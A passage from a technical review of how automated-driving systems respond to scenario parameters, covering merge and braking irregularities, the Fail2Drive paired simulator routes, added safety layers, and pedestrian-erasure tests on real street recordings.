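| 10–60 m | Merged safely |
| 65 m | Waited |
| 70–80 m | Merged safely |
| 85 m | Waited |
| 90 m and more | Merged safely |

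Waiting is safe, but some lane changes ended in crashes, in a similar pattern. With Apollo at 10 m/s and another car 60 metres behind the estimated merging point in the target lane, the two collided when the free road ahead was 40 to 55 metres. The lane change succeeded at 60 to 70 metres, but the cars collided again from 75 metres on. A tester who tried only 65 metres would have concluded that all longer distances were safe. The testers had switched off the option in Apollo that made its behaviour depend on processing speed, so these differences do not come from random variation between runs.

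Some of the irregularity comes from the other car, which an autopilot also controlled. In the 15 m/s merge, Apollo merged when that car started 65 to 80 metres away, mostly waited when it started 90 to 155 metres away, and merged again from 160 metres. In the middle range, the other car shifted sideways within its lane and passed first. When it started closer, it did not have time to do this and stopped to let Apollo in. The starting distance was a correct parameter, but the result also depended on how the other car reacted, which the tester did not set.

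### Rotated traffic and an extra car

Rotating a whole traffic situation on the map while keeping all relative distances and speeds also gives an equally difficult test, because exactly the same ways of driving remain safe. Li and colleagues report from the 2024 work that this rotation alone can make a system pass one test and fail the other. That work covered only the four modular systems, so changes in camera images cannot explain the result.

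Rotating the whole scene raises a different problem from the one in PlanT 2.0, where turning the vehicle relative to the road changed its predicted speed. A vehicle's angle to its lane can matter for safety, but the whole scene's compass direction should not. Testers could add compass direction to the parameter list, but few would think of it because traffic rules do not depend on it. For a camera-based network, turning a real road would also change the sun's position in the images, so the test would no longer isolate direction.

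With one car approaching 35 metres from the merge point, LMDrive merged ahead of it. Li and colleagues then added a second car 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference, but LMDrive waited for both to pass. This was a single example and the outcome was safe, but a prediction based on a logical scenario with one approaching car would have been wrong for a slightly busier road.

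### Braking that depends on when it started

Determinacy matters because testers cannot start a run from every possible state. A vehicle that stops safely from 20 m/s passes through 15 m/s on the way, and a tester would like to count the run as evidence for 15 m/s as well. This works with constant braking, because the remaining stopping distance depends only on the vehicle's current speed.

Apollo needs 50.0 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and it covers the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 m/s. A vehicle that starts braking at 15 m/s needs 31.7 metres. According to Li and colleagues, the braking rate depends on the time since braking began as well as on the speed. Apollo's braking takes time to build up, and a vehicle that has slowed from 20 m/s is already braking hard at 15 m/s. The gap is larger at higher speeds. A vehicle that starts braking at 27.5 m/s needs 26.0 metres more to stop than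 one that has slowed to that speed from 30 m/s.

Of the eight systems, only LGSVL is determinate in braking, and none is determinate in acceleration. In one example, the CARLA autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, accelerated through an intersection ahead of another car, reaching 6.3 m/s after 2.7 metres, and stopped in time behind a stationary car. Li and colleagues then started a new run from the 2.7-metre point at 6.3 m/s, with the other car where it had been at that moment. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the other car.

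This result is weaker evidence against scenario parameters than it first appears. In Apollo's case, the missing parameter is one an engineer can name. A tester could add the current deceleration to the starting state, which would distinguish a vehicle that is already braking from one that has yet to begin. The count of seven also overstates the number of independent findings. Li and colleagues note that InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive brake and accelerate in the same way because their controllers have the same settings. The lack of determinacy in these three therefore reflects the controller more than the network. It is also easier to fix, since a developer can make the controller determinate by having it compute each step from the current state alone.

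### Varying one measured factor at a time

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, looked for similar irregularities in newer systems. They built seven families of CARLA scenarios, each varying one measured factor, such as corridor width or the time gap in oncoming traffic. The factor is a distance or a time in six families and the type of roadside object in the seventh. For each value they ran three simulations and recorded how often the system attempted the passage and how often it got through without contact. A failure boundary is a value at which either rate crosses one half. A regular system fails on one side of it and passes on the other.

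They tested five networks with sensor input: BridgeDrive, HiP-AD, SimLingo, and two successors of Transfuser, TFv6 and TF++. They also tested two privileged planners, which receive the true positions of objects from the simulator. These were PlanT 2.0 and a rule-based expert that served as a reference.

Some boundaries were clear. In one family, two parked cars narrowed a corridor from 3.64 metres until it was closed. The automated vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues counted anything below 2.30 metres as blocked. The expert drove through only where it could pass without contact. Its boundary was 3.14 metres in all three series of runs, so it refused some corridors that counted as open. TFv6 attempted corridors wider than about 2.82 metres and passed without contact above about 2.84 metres. With three runs per width, both values are uncertain by roughly half a metre, but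 this is the pattern a tester would hope for. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempted every width, including the closed corridor, and BridgeDrive pushed a parked car up to 55 metres.

A clean boundary in one scenario family did not carry over to another. A second corridor had a vending machine on the left and two street barriers on the right. The table compares the width at and above which each network got through without contact.

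| Network | Between two parked cars | Between vending machine and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |
| TF++ | 2.79 m | 2.69 m |
| TFv6 | 2.84 m | 2.69 m |
| BridgeDrive | 2.90 m | 2.77 m |
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |

Of the five systems, HiP-AD got through the narrowest corridor between the parked cars but needed the widest one between the machine and the barriers, and SimLingo did the reverse. The minimum width SimLingo needed differed by almost a metre between the two settings, so whether it could pass through a 3-metre corridor depended on what stood beside it. The differences for the other three systems are small compared with the uncertainty. The objects also differ in shape and position, so their appearance may not be the cause, but width alone did not predict the result.

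Oncoming traffic produced the least regular results. The vehicle had to turn left across a line of cars, and Bulat and colleagues changed the gap between the cars by varying either their speed or their spacing. They describe the profiles as "far from monotone". When they varied the speed, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones. TFv6's estimated boundary is 2.87 seconds, but its uncertainty range, from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, is too wide for a tester to know where the danger begins.

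Most systems attempted the turn at almost every gap. Each faced 29 gaps that were too short to cross safely, whether the vehicle started from a standstill or was already rolling. The expert waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned systems at none. The length of the gap had little influence on whether most systems went, so many of their successful turns may be due more to favourable timing than to judgement, as with the vehicle that ignores the other car in the merge example.

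In another family, a vending machine and two waste bins stood in increasingly intrusive positions beside an otherwise open road. TFv6 stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into its lane. It passed in every run only at the deepest intrusion. Bulat and colleagues suspect that it reacts to the clutter rather than to the obstruction.

Another family placed fourteen different objects half a metre into the lane, with about 8 metres of free road beside them. TFv6 drove past twelve of them every time but stopped for the vending machine and the plastic chair in two of three runs each. That is only four stops in 42 runs, but if more runs confirmed the difference, a logical scenario that lists "static obstacle, 0.5 m into the lane" would miss it, because it treats a chair and a traffic cone the same.

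### Research models in a simulator

A manufacturer could object that these results do not apply to its product because the end-to-end networks in both studies are research models that drove in a simulator. The objection is reasonable, especially for the eight-system study. Li and colleagues measured top speeds of 4.0 m/s for Transfuser, 5.0 m/s for InterFuser and 6.5 m/s for MILE and LMDrive, or about 14 to 23 km/h. Tests of networks that never exceed cycling speed cannot provide failure rates for a motorway system. Li and colleagues point out that low speeds may also hide flaws that appear only at higher speeds.

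Bulat and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave open whether the same boundaries would appear on real vehicles. Production networks train on far more data, and developers often add rule-based checks. These checks may help. InterFuser, the only network in the eight-system study with a rule-based safety module, was also the only one of the four networks without a total failure. But it still failed easier merges and lane changes after passing harder ones.

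The objection is therefore a reason not to apply the percentages to production networks, but it does not show that those networks respond regularly. Apollo received exact positions and still crashed in lane changes with more free road ahead than in others it had completed safely. The newer networks had clean boundaries in one scenario family and none in another, so a clean boundary in one family does not guarantee one in the next.

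Li and colleagues go further and find it hard to imagine how developers could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system. Four slow research networks are weak evidence for such a general claim. The evidence does support a more modest requirement that a manufacturer show its own system is regular in a region before generalizing from a few tested points to the whole region.

### What a tester can still claim

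Unless a system responds consistently, passing one test shows little about how it will do in others. If Apollo were rational, one successful merge at 15 m/s with the other car at 103.3 metres and the stationary car at 40.1 metres would make it unnecessary to test any larger pair of distances up to 320 metres. Otherwise, testing that region in 5-metre steps takes about 2,400 runs for a single starting speed, and failures could still lie between the steps. Apollo actually waited at this critical point and at every tested distance of the other car up to 155 metres, so the hardest test did not show whether it could merge safely.

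The 2024 tests added points only where results differed. When two runs 40 metres apart both succeeded, the tests added no points between them, so they may have missed irregularities too.

Random sampling works even when a system's responses are not smooth. If a system passes the hardest test but fails at 2% of the points in the supposedly safe region, a tester who runs only the hardest test will miss those failures. Drawing 150 points at random from the region gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, random tests support a weaker claim, such as "fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases drawn from this distribution" rather than "passes at every gap above 29 metres".

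The tester also has to repeat the work when the developer retrains the network. Bulat and colleagues tracked a warehouse robot's end-to-end navigation network through additional training. In aisles with stacked cartons that were not part of the training, the original network drove through 11 of 35 open gaps without contact and stopped at all 15 blocked ones. The fully retrained version drove through all 35 open gaps but hit the cartons at all 15 blocked ones.

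## Paired simulator routes that change one thing

Bulat and colleagues observed that TFv6 drove past a traffic cone every time but sometimes stopped for a plastic chair in the same position. Paired tests can measure how much such differences matter. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) ran these tests in *Fail2Drive* on 100 pairs of short closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator.

The two routes in a pair share the same stretch of road, starting points and traffic. The familiar route has a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary road with no incident, while the changed route has a scenario from one of 17 new classes. The routes average 219 metres, so each contains a single situation, and they lie in a simulated area of 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural districts. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios but allow pretraining on other data.

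The scenario classes fall into four groups. The last column gives the average change in a combined score for the four strongest learned drivers.

| Group | Changed routes | Correct response | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Blocked road, wall across the road, pedestrians walking in the lane, pedestrian crossing beside a construction site | Stop and wait, or follow slowly | −53.6% |
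| Steering | Parked car at an unusual angle, construction site with parts missing or replaced, unfamiliar obstacles | Steer round the obstacle | −33.6% |
| Braking | Animal instead of a pedestrian, partly covered stop sign, braking car without brake lights, ordinary car taking priority, pedestrian stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| Irrelevant changes | Construction site beside the lane or in the opposite lane, printed child or red light on an advertisement or bus stop, objects that leave the lane free, crowd on the pavement | Drive on | −4.4% |

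The combined score is the harmonic mean of two measures. The driving score is the share of the route that the vehicle completes, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. The success rate is the share of routes that it completes without an infraction. On the changed routes, the network SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives

2 × 71.7 × 55.0 / (71.7 + 55.0) = 62.2.

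The driving score can be higher for a run that pushes past a blockage than for one that stops. In a completely closed corridor, Bulat and colleagues recorded a driving score of 54.5 for a BridgeDrive run that pushed past the blockage and 39.1 for a TFv6 run that stopped. The success rate guards against this because a run with a collision cannot count as a success. In Fail2Drive, the simulator also removes a blockage after 60 seconds, so a vehicle that waits can still finish the route.

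### What the pairs isolate

The pairs isolate different kinds of change. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the vehicle has much the same task on both routes, so a difference in the result points to the animal's looks or movement. For the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route is an empty road. A driver that fails only on the changed route may not recognise the obstacle, or it may never have learned to stop and wait for anything.

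These changed routes are also harder by Li and colleagues' definition, because driving on at normal speed is safe only on the empty road. The 53.6% drop therefore mixes the effects of unfamiliarity and a harder task. The drop was much smaller in the braking group, which gives a cleaner measure of sensitivity to appearance.

### Seven learned drivers and a rule-based expert

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned drivers and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds. Along with networks mentioned earlier, they tested TCP, which is a small network with one camera, and Orion, which plans with the help of a language model. The table shows relative drops, so SimLingo's fall from 79.3% to 55.0% appears as 30.6% rather than 24.3 percentage points.

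| Driver | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Change in success | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
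| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The success rate of the learned drivers fell by 22.8% on average. The rule-based expert's fell by only 1.8%, which shows that a vehicle can complete nearly all the changed routes. The researchers extended an existing expert specifically to handle the new scenarios, so this result doesn't show that rules generalize better than learning. The expert also receives exact information from the simulator, so its success doesn't prove that camera images would provide enough information in time.

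The most informative result is PlanT 2.0's, a model the same three researchers had built. It takes no images as input, so light, colour and texture cannot have caused its failures. It had the best combined score of the learned drivers on the familiar routes (86.4), but its score fell by a quarter on the changed routes, to 64.8, below TF++ at 67.5.

Results for the weakest drivers are hard to interpret. UniAD's combined score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only to 13.0. The analysis by group therefore covers only HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0, whose combined scores on the familiar routes exceed 70.

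### A wall with a road printed on it

On the wall routes, a large wall stands across the road. Four of the five walls show a full-size photograph of a road, and the fifth shows a brick pattern. All four strong drivers fell from a combined score of around 100 to 0. SimLingo followed the road in one of the photographs and identified a vehicle in it.

A combined score of 0 means that no run succeeded, so every driver failed at the plain brick wall as well as at the walls printed with photographs, and comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the photographs. Mistaking a picture for a road fits SimLingo's behaviour, but it does not explain the whole result, because PlanT 2.0 receives no images and TF++ has lidar, which measures the distance to a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

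The failures on blocked roads, which have no misleading pictures, point to a missing behaviour. Trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole width of the road, and the vehicle has to wait. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score although it received the exact position of the obstacles. TF++ lost only 26.7%, but in one example it correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. Checking only its detections would not have revealed that fault.

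On other routes, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it hit the pedestrians in 87% of cases. SimLingo also describes the situation in text, and its descriptions often included a nonexistent car or cyclist. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language in its training data. SimLingo did plan to slow down, but not enough to avoid a collision when the pedestrians paused.

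### Construction sites without signs or cones

In a standard CARLA construction site, a warning sign and traffic cones surround the obstacle, and the correct response is to change lanes. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed or replaced some of these objects. Removing the main warning sign lowered TF++'s combined score from 33.15 to 0, but SimLingo's only from 75.74 to 56.12. PlanT 2.0 reacted to the cones instead. Removing them while leaving the large warning sign lowered its score from 100 to 0.

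The result for PlanT 2.0 is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the planner had the sign's exact position but did not steer round it when the cones were absent. It also made the opposite error, swerving to avoid a single mailbox on the centreline that left its lane free, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would stand at a construction site. The researchers had already found this sensitivity to cones in open-loop tests, and the new experiments show that it also affects closed-loop driving.

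The evidence is weaker for TF++. The researchers suspect it had learned the lidar pattern of the complete construction site, since SimLingo, which has no lidar, coped better without the sign. But the two networks differ in much more than their sensors, and TF++ already failed many of the unaltered construction routes. A test that changed only the lidar data would provide better evidence.

The networks drove poorly around unfamiliar obstacles, even large and clearly visible ones. Combined scores fell to between 11.44 and 11.90 for HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, and to 22.78 for TF++. In one case, an obstacle appeared plainly in TF++'s lidar data, but the network did not draw a bounding box around it. Many of the obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's original objects, so the researchers think texture differences are unlikely to be the main cause.

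When cars were parked at unusual angles, HiP-AD and TF++ often predicted the angle CARLA normally uses. The models sometimes still got past, because avoiding the car required only a small change of path.

### Animals, stop signs and ordinary cars

The drivers performed much better when they only had to brake for something unfamiliar. When animals replaced CARLA's pedestrians on the road, the detectors of HiP-AD and TF++ were more likely to trigger the right response to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to classify an animal as a pedestrian if it had visible, human-like legs, and it placed the bounding box around the legs. Its response therefore depended on the animal's body shape, although it needs to brake for a pig as much as for a deer.

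Snow, stickers and other textures on stop signs could affect only three of the four drivers, because PlanT 2.0 has no camera input. HiP-AD and TF++ were unaffected, while SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of the scenarios. The increase came from the textures that covered most of the sign. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which the simulator counted as an infraction. These failures are less serious than driving through the junction, but they show that the texture changed the network's driving.

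Other routes required the vehicle to yield to a car that ignored its right of way. CARLA's standard version of this scenario uses an emergency vehicle. When an ordinary car replaced it, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often, apparently because both had learned to expect such behaviour only from emergency vehicles.

Irrelevant changes usually did little harm. HiP-AD's combined score rose by 4.1%, while PlanT 2.0's fell by 13.7%, the largest drop among the four models. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo both drove about 10% more slowly on average. SimLingo slowed down for a construction site beside its lane, as if to change lanes, but usually carried on.

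### Which parameters were missing

Most of these changes can become parameters. The table sorts the cases by which of the three shortfalls described earlier fits best.

| Case | Parameter that would cover it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, plain wall | Free width beside the obstacle, down to zero | Missing parameter |
| Pedestrians walking in the lane | Direction of movement of the pedestrians | Missing parameter |
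| Unfamiliar obstacles | Shape and size of the obstacle | Missing parameter |
| Parked car at an unusual angle | Angle to the lane | Irregular response |
| Ordinary car taking priority | Type of vehicle | Irregular response |
| Animals | Type of road user | Irregular response |
| Construction site without sign or cones | Presence of each object | Learned association |
| Mailbox on the centreline | Type of object that leaves the lane free | Learned association |
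| Stop sign with snow or stickers | Share of the sign that is covered | Missing parameter |

Vehicle type is a standard parameter, but a tester who tried only an emergency vehicle would probably not have expected the response to an ordinary car to be worse. This difference comes from a learned association. The same applies to the animals, where the legs mattered more than the type of road user. A single pair also shows only two values of a parameter, so it cannot reveal the width or angle at which a driver starts to fail. Finding that width takes tests at many widths, like those of Bulat and colleagues.

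Only a few cases in the table concern appearance in the narrow sense. The others concern shape, layout and required behaviour, which a logical scenario can describe without specifying pixels. Anyone who thinks carefully about obstacles can think of a completely blocked road. The cones are harder to anticipate because they are not the obstacle, and a sensible driver would steer round the construction site with or without them.

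Adding every such object to the parameter list requires many runs. If one sign and six cones can each be present or absent, a single construction site has 2⁷ = 128 versions, even before the tester moves any objects. A tester who suspects a shortcut can instead remove each object in turn, which takes seven versions, but this would miss a driver that fails only when two objects are absent.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also released a toolbox that turns many of these features into settings. Users can choose objects, rotate them and place them in a scene without editing CARLA's code. The package contains 17 animals, four walls, five altered stop signs and printed images of a running child and a red light. The researchers removed the painted word STOP from one part of the map so that testers can check whether a driver relies on the marking instead of the sign. Users can also run the rule-based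 expert to check whether a new scenario is solvable. The project page has a hub for sharing scenarios and a leaderboard for comparing drivers.

### How far the results reach

The researchers limit their claims to controlled tests in simulation because CARLA's images are only partly realistic. They regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. Even the first part of that claim applies only to networks trained in CARLA, as these were. A network trained on recordings of real streets could fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial.

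They also acknowledge that no test can cover every rare situation, and that large pretrained models may have seen similar objects in other data. The paired design partly makes up for the lack of realism. The images are artificial in the same way on both routes, so the difference in results measures the effect of the change within the simulator.

The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each class has only about six pairs, each with three runs per driver. If a particular change appears on only one route and a driver fails all three runs, its true failure rate there could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Group averages are therefore more reliable than any single drop from 100 to 0.

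### Newer drivers and added safety layers

Newer drivers score higher on both kinds of route, but the gap between the two kinds has hardly changed. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these drivers on Fail2Drive. Its own system, also called BLUE, adds a small network to SimLingo that decides for each frame whether SimLingo should generate text before it plans. The table also includes results for SparseDriveV2, another camera-based driver, and for three drivers with AutoAgent0, a checking and recovery layer described in *AutoAgent0* (2026).

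| Driver | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | −28.8% |
| UniAD with AutoAgent0 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 0% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% | −5.5% |
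| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | −10.5% |

The first five drivers in the table lost 22.0% on average, compared with 22.8% for the original seven. The best result of a sensor-based driver on the changed routes improved from 61.1% to 75.0%. But BridgeDrive failed five times as often on changed routes as on familiar ones (25% against 5%), while the older TF++ failed less than twice as often (38.9% against 21.5%). Testing only on familiar routes would therefore underestimate BridgeDrive's failures by a larger factor than TF++'s.

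Additional training can improve a driver's performance on new scenarios without including them. *RoG-DAgger* trained SimLingo on corrections from a rule-based expert, which took over in simulated drives after an infraction or shortly before a collision became unavoidable. SimLingo's success on the changed routes rose from 55% to 66%. The training used CARLA's public routes, so the gain came from better recovery and more varied manoeuvres, not from practice with walls or animals.

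The larger improvements come from adding software around an unchanged network. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds five explicit rules that correct TFv6's throttle, brake and steering commands. One rule uses radar to brake for any solid object on the planned path, even if the network has no category for it. Success on Fail2Drive rose by 15%, and the loss on unfamiliar scenes fell by almost half. This supports the view that the driver could avoid many of the failures by detecting an obstacle without identifying it.

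AutoAgent0 checks each plan against a separately built picture of the scene. If no plan passes, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or steering round the obstacle. Checking alone reduced SparseDriveV2's collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. However, success across both kinds of route fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the vehicle had no good alternative to the rejected plans. Better detection and the recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4%, and using the simulator's true scene data raised it to 90.3%.

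Some of the gain therefore comes from additional perception, including detectors trained for pedestrians and static obstacles. Steering remains the main problem. *AutoAgent0* reports that where unfamiliar obstacles left little room, many avoided collisions ended with the vehicle standing still because no available manoeuvre fitted.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, for a system that combines unchanged networks with programmed driving skills. With BridgeDrive, the system succeeded on 96.5% of routes, averaged over familiar and changed ones. But its developers had used runs on Fail2Drive to revise the skills. The system raised SimLingo's average success from 67.2% to 80.0% before that revision and to 92.0% after it. The network's weights stayed fixed, so the revision arguably complied with the ban on training. But the last 12 percentage points were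 gained on situations the developers had studied, so they don't predict how the system would respond to new ones.

That distinction matters when compiling a list of test scenarios, because developers can fix every failure on the list while others remain. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) suggests covering behaviours instead, because countless rare situations require only a few responses, such as emergency braking. After training on edited scenes that contained no animals, a driving model also planned shorter paths when unfamiliar objects blocked the way, and its plans for the unedited scenes barely changed. These results come from single plans, not complete drives. For a logical scenario, the approach would mean naming the required response, such as stopping and waiting, and testing it with several obstacles, including some the developers have never seen.

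## Street recordings with the input altered

The Fail2Drive pairs use only simulated images, and networks may respond differently to real ones. Recordings of real streets avoid this problem, but a tester cannot drive a new path through a recording. A tester can still edit the recording and compare a network's plans for the original and edited versions. This is a paired test because the rest of the traffic keeps its positions and speeds.

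Two experiments from 2026 altered street recordings. One edited the pictures and measured how far the planned path moved, and the other withheld the pictures and measured how much of a benchmark score remained.

### One frame in three versions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six released planners on three versions of the same street frames: as recorded, with one pedestrian erased, and darkened by a filter that imitates night. DiffusionDrive and LTF, a camera-only variant of Transfuser, use a front camera and the vehicle's own speed and acceleration. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses lidar. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models, which process camera images with a language model to produce a path. SimLingo had been trained only in the CARLA simulator, so its training data included no real streets.

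Yang and colleagues took 236 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Each showed a pedestrian near the vehicle's path, mostly 5 to 15 metres ahead. One program traced the pedestrian's outline and another filled it with plausible background. For the lidar planner, the researchers also deleted the laser points that had hit the pedestrian. Realistic filling matters because a black or blurred patch is itself an unusual input. *What Do They See?* (2026), which erases objects from nuScenes images one at a time, also uses realistic filling, so that a change in the output comes from the missing object and not the edit.

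The filter darkened the whole image, weakened its colours and added a blue tint and random noise. Yang and colleagues checked the edits with an independent object detector, which found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 89.9% of the darkened ones and 8.5% of those edited to remove the pedestrian. As a further check, they pasted filled-in patches onto empty road. These patches moved the plans only 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did, so most of the erasure's effect came from the missing person.

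### Two displacements and their ratio

Each plan gives the vehicle's position over the next 2.5 seconds. The distance D between two plans is the average gap between the positions they give for the same moment. With O for the original frame, R for the frame with the pedestrian removed and N for the night-style frame, Yang and colleagues define

F = D(plan for O, plan for R)

I = D(plan for O, plan for N)

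F measures how far the pedestrian moved the plan, and I measures how far the filter moved it. Suppose a planner brakes steadily at *a* m/s² for the pedestrian and would otherwise hold its speed. After *t* seconds, the braking plan is *at*²/2 metres behind the other plan. Over 2.5 seconds, this gap averages *a* × 2.5²/6, or about 1.04*a* metres, so gentle braking at 0.5 m/s² gives an F of about half a metre.

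Yang and colleagues then divide the average F by the average I. They expect a planner that responds to people and ignores lighting to have a ratio far above 1. All six ratios were below 1.

| Planner | Ratio of F to I | Planned speed under the filter | Clearance to the pedestrian under the filter | Planned distance relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m | 0.50 |
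| LTF | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m | 0.79 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m | 0.88 |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m | 2.19 |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | −0.3% | about 0 | 1.01 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m | 1.13 |

Erasing the pedestrian moved the plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the filter did. None of the 95% confidence intervals for these ratios extends above 0.58, so the smaller effect is not due to chance in which frames were chosen.

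### Whether the two edits are comparable

The filter changes every pixel, but erasing a person changes very few. A person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide who stands 10 metres away fills about 1% of an image that covers 13 by 7 metres at that distance. A network could therefore attend properly to people and still shift its plan more in response to the filter. The pasted patches are a fairer comparison because they also alter only a small area and are irrelevant to driving. The planners responded six to twenty times as strongly to erasing the person as to pasting a patch, which is the opposite of what the ratio suggests.

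The filter is also a poor substitute for night. It adds no headlights, street lamps or reflections, so part of I may measure how the planner reacts to a strange-looking picture. The correct plan may also change in the dark, since a careful driver who cannot see as far slows down. DiffusionDriveV2 slowed by 8%, which is arguably sensible, but this raises its I and lowers its ratio. In about a tenth of the darkened frames, the detector no longer found the pedestrian. When Yang and colleagues kept only frames whose edits the detector confirmed, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64.

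Some of the frames show pedestrians who are off the road and require no reaction. F should be close to zero in those frames, and including them lowers the average. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a planner neglects people.

DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to drive faster under the filter, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. The size of the edit may explain why the plans changed, but speeding up is not a good response to a darker scene. DiffusionDrive's case is the mildest because its plans originally covered only half the human driver's distance. SimLingo's plans already covered more than twice the human driver's distance, and the filter lengthened them further. The filter changed no traffic parameter, so a logical scenario without lighting would have predicted identical plans.

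Not every planner is this sensitive. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 kept almost the same average speed and clearance. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) also cites earlier work in which severely corrupting the images barely changed the plans, while changing the speed input had strong effects. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of lighting on each planner separately.

### Pedestrians on the planned path

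Yang and colleagues also counted how often planners avoided a pedestrian. They used 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM. In most of them, the recording car stood still and a plan to stay put was correct. To create cases that needed a reaction, they reran each scene with the speed input set to 4 and to 8 m/s. They kept only cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path, which left 787 of 4,428 combinations of planner, scene and speed.

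A response counted as avoidance if it moved the plan by at least half a metre and raised the clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified. The filter hardly affects this figure. The researchers made no darkened plans at 4 and 8 m/s, so only the few cases at the recorded speed also required a response to move the plan further than the filter did. The objections to the ratio therefore hardly apply here.

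The measure of clearance has a weakness of its own, however. It averages the distance to the pedestrian over the full 2.5 seconds, including the time after a plan has driven past or through the pedestrian's position. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres ahead of a car driving at 8 m/s:

- A plan that ignores the pedestrian reaches them after 1.25 seconds and ends 10 metres beyond. Its distance to the pedestrian averages 5.0 metres.
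- A plan that brakes at 4 m/s² stops 2 metres short after 2 seconds. Its distance averages 4.1 metres.

The safe plan loses 0.9 metres of clearance by this measure and would not count as avoidance, so the 1.9% figure may leave out some emergency stops.

Other measurements indicate that there were few stops to miss. In the example, braking shortens the plan by 12 metres. For each of the six planners, the median change in planned distance was no more than 0.08 metres, so the typical plan did not slow down for the pedestrian. Collision rates tell the same story. On the nuScenes frames, with the speed input at 8 m/s, Yang and colleagues counted the share of plans that hit the pedestrian:

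| Planner | Pedestrian visible | Pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

If a planner braked for people, the first percentage would be far below the second. Only DiffusionDriveV2 comes close to that pattern, and its rates are low in both columns. The collision rate depended mainly on the length of the planned path. DiffusionDrive rarely hit anyone because its planned paths were short, much like the vehicle in the merge example that passes most tests without responding to the other car.

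An open-loop test can underrate a system that would react one frame later, but at 8 m/s a car has little time to wait. Stopping 2 metres short of a pedestrian 10 metres away takes 4 m/s² of braking if the car starts at once, and 8 m/s² if it waits half a second. At 4 m/s, the car needs only 1 m/s² and can wait, so a plan without braking is less alarming.

The changed speeds raise a different doubt, because most of these recordings come from a stationary car. A speed input of 8 m/s contradicts the images, especially for planners that receive several frames in a row. At the recorded speeds, a planner reacted in only one of the 53 cases that called for a reaction. That is also 1.9%, although one success is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

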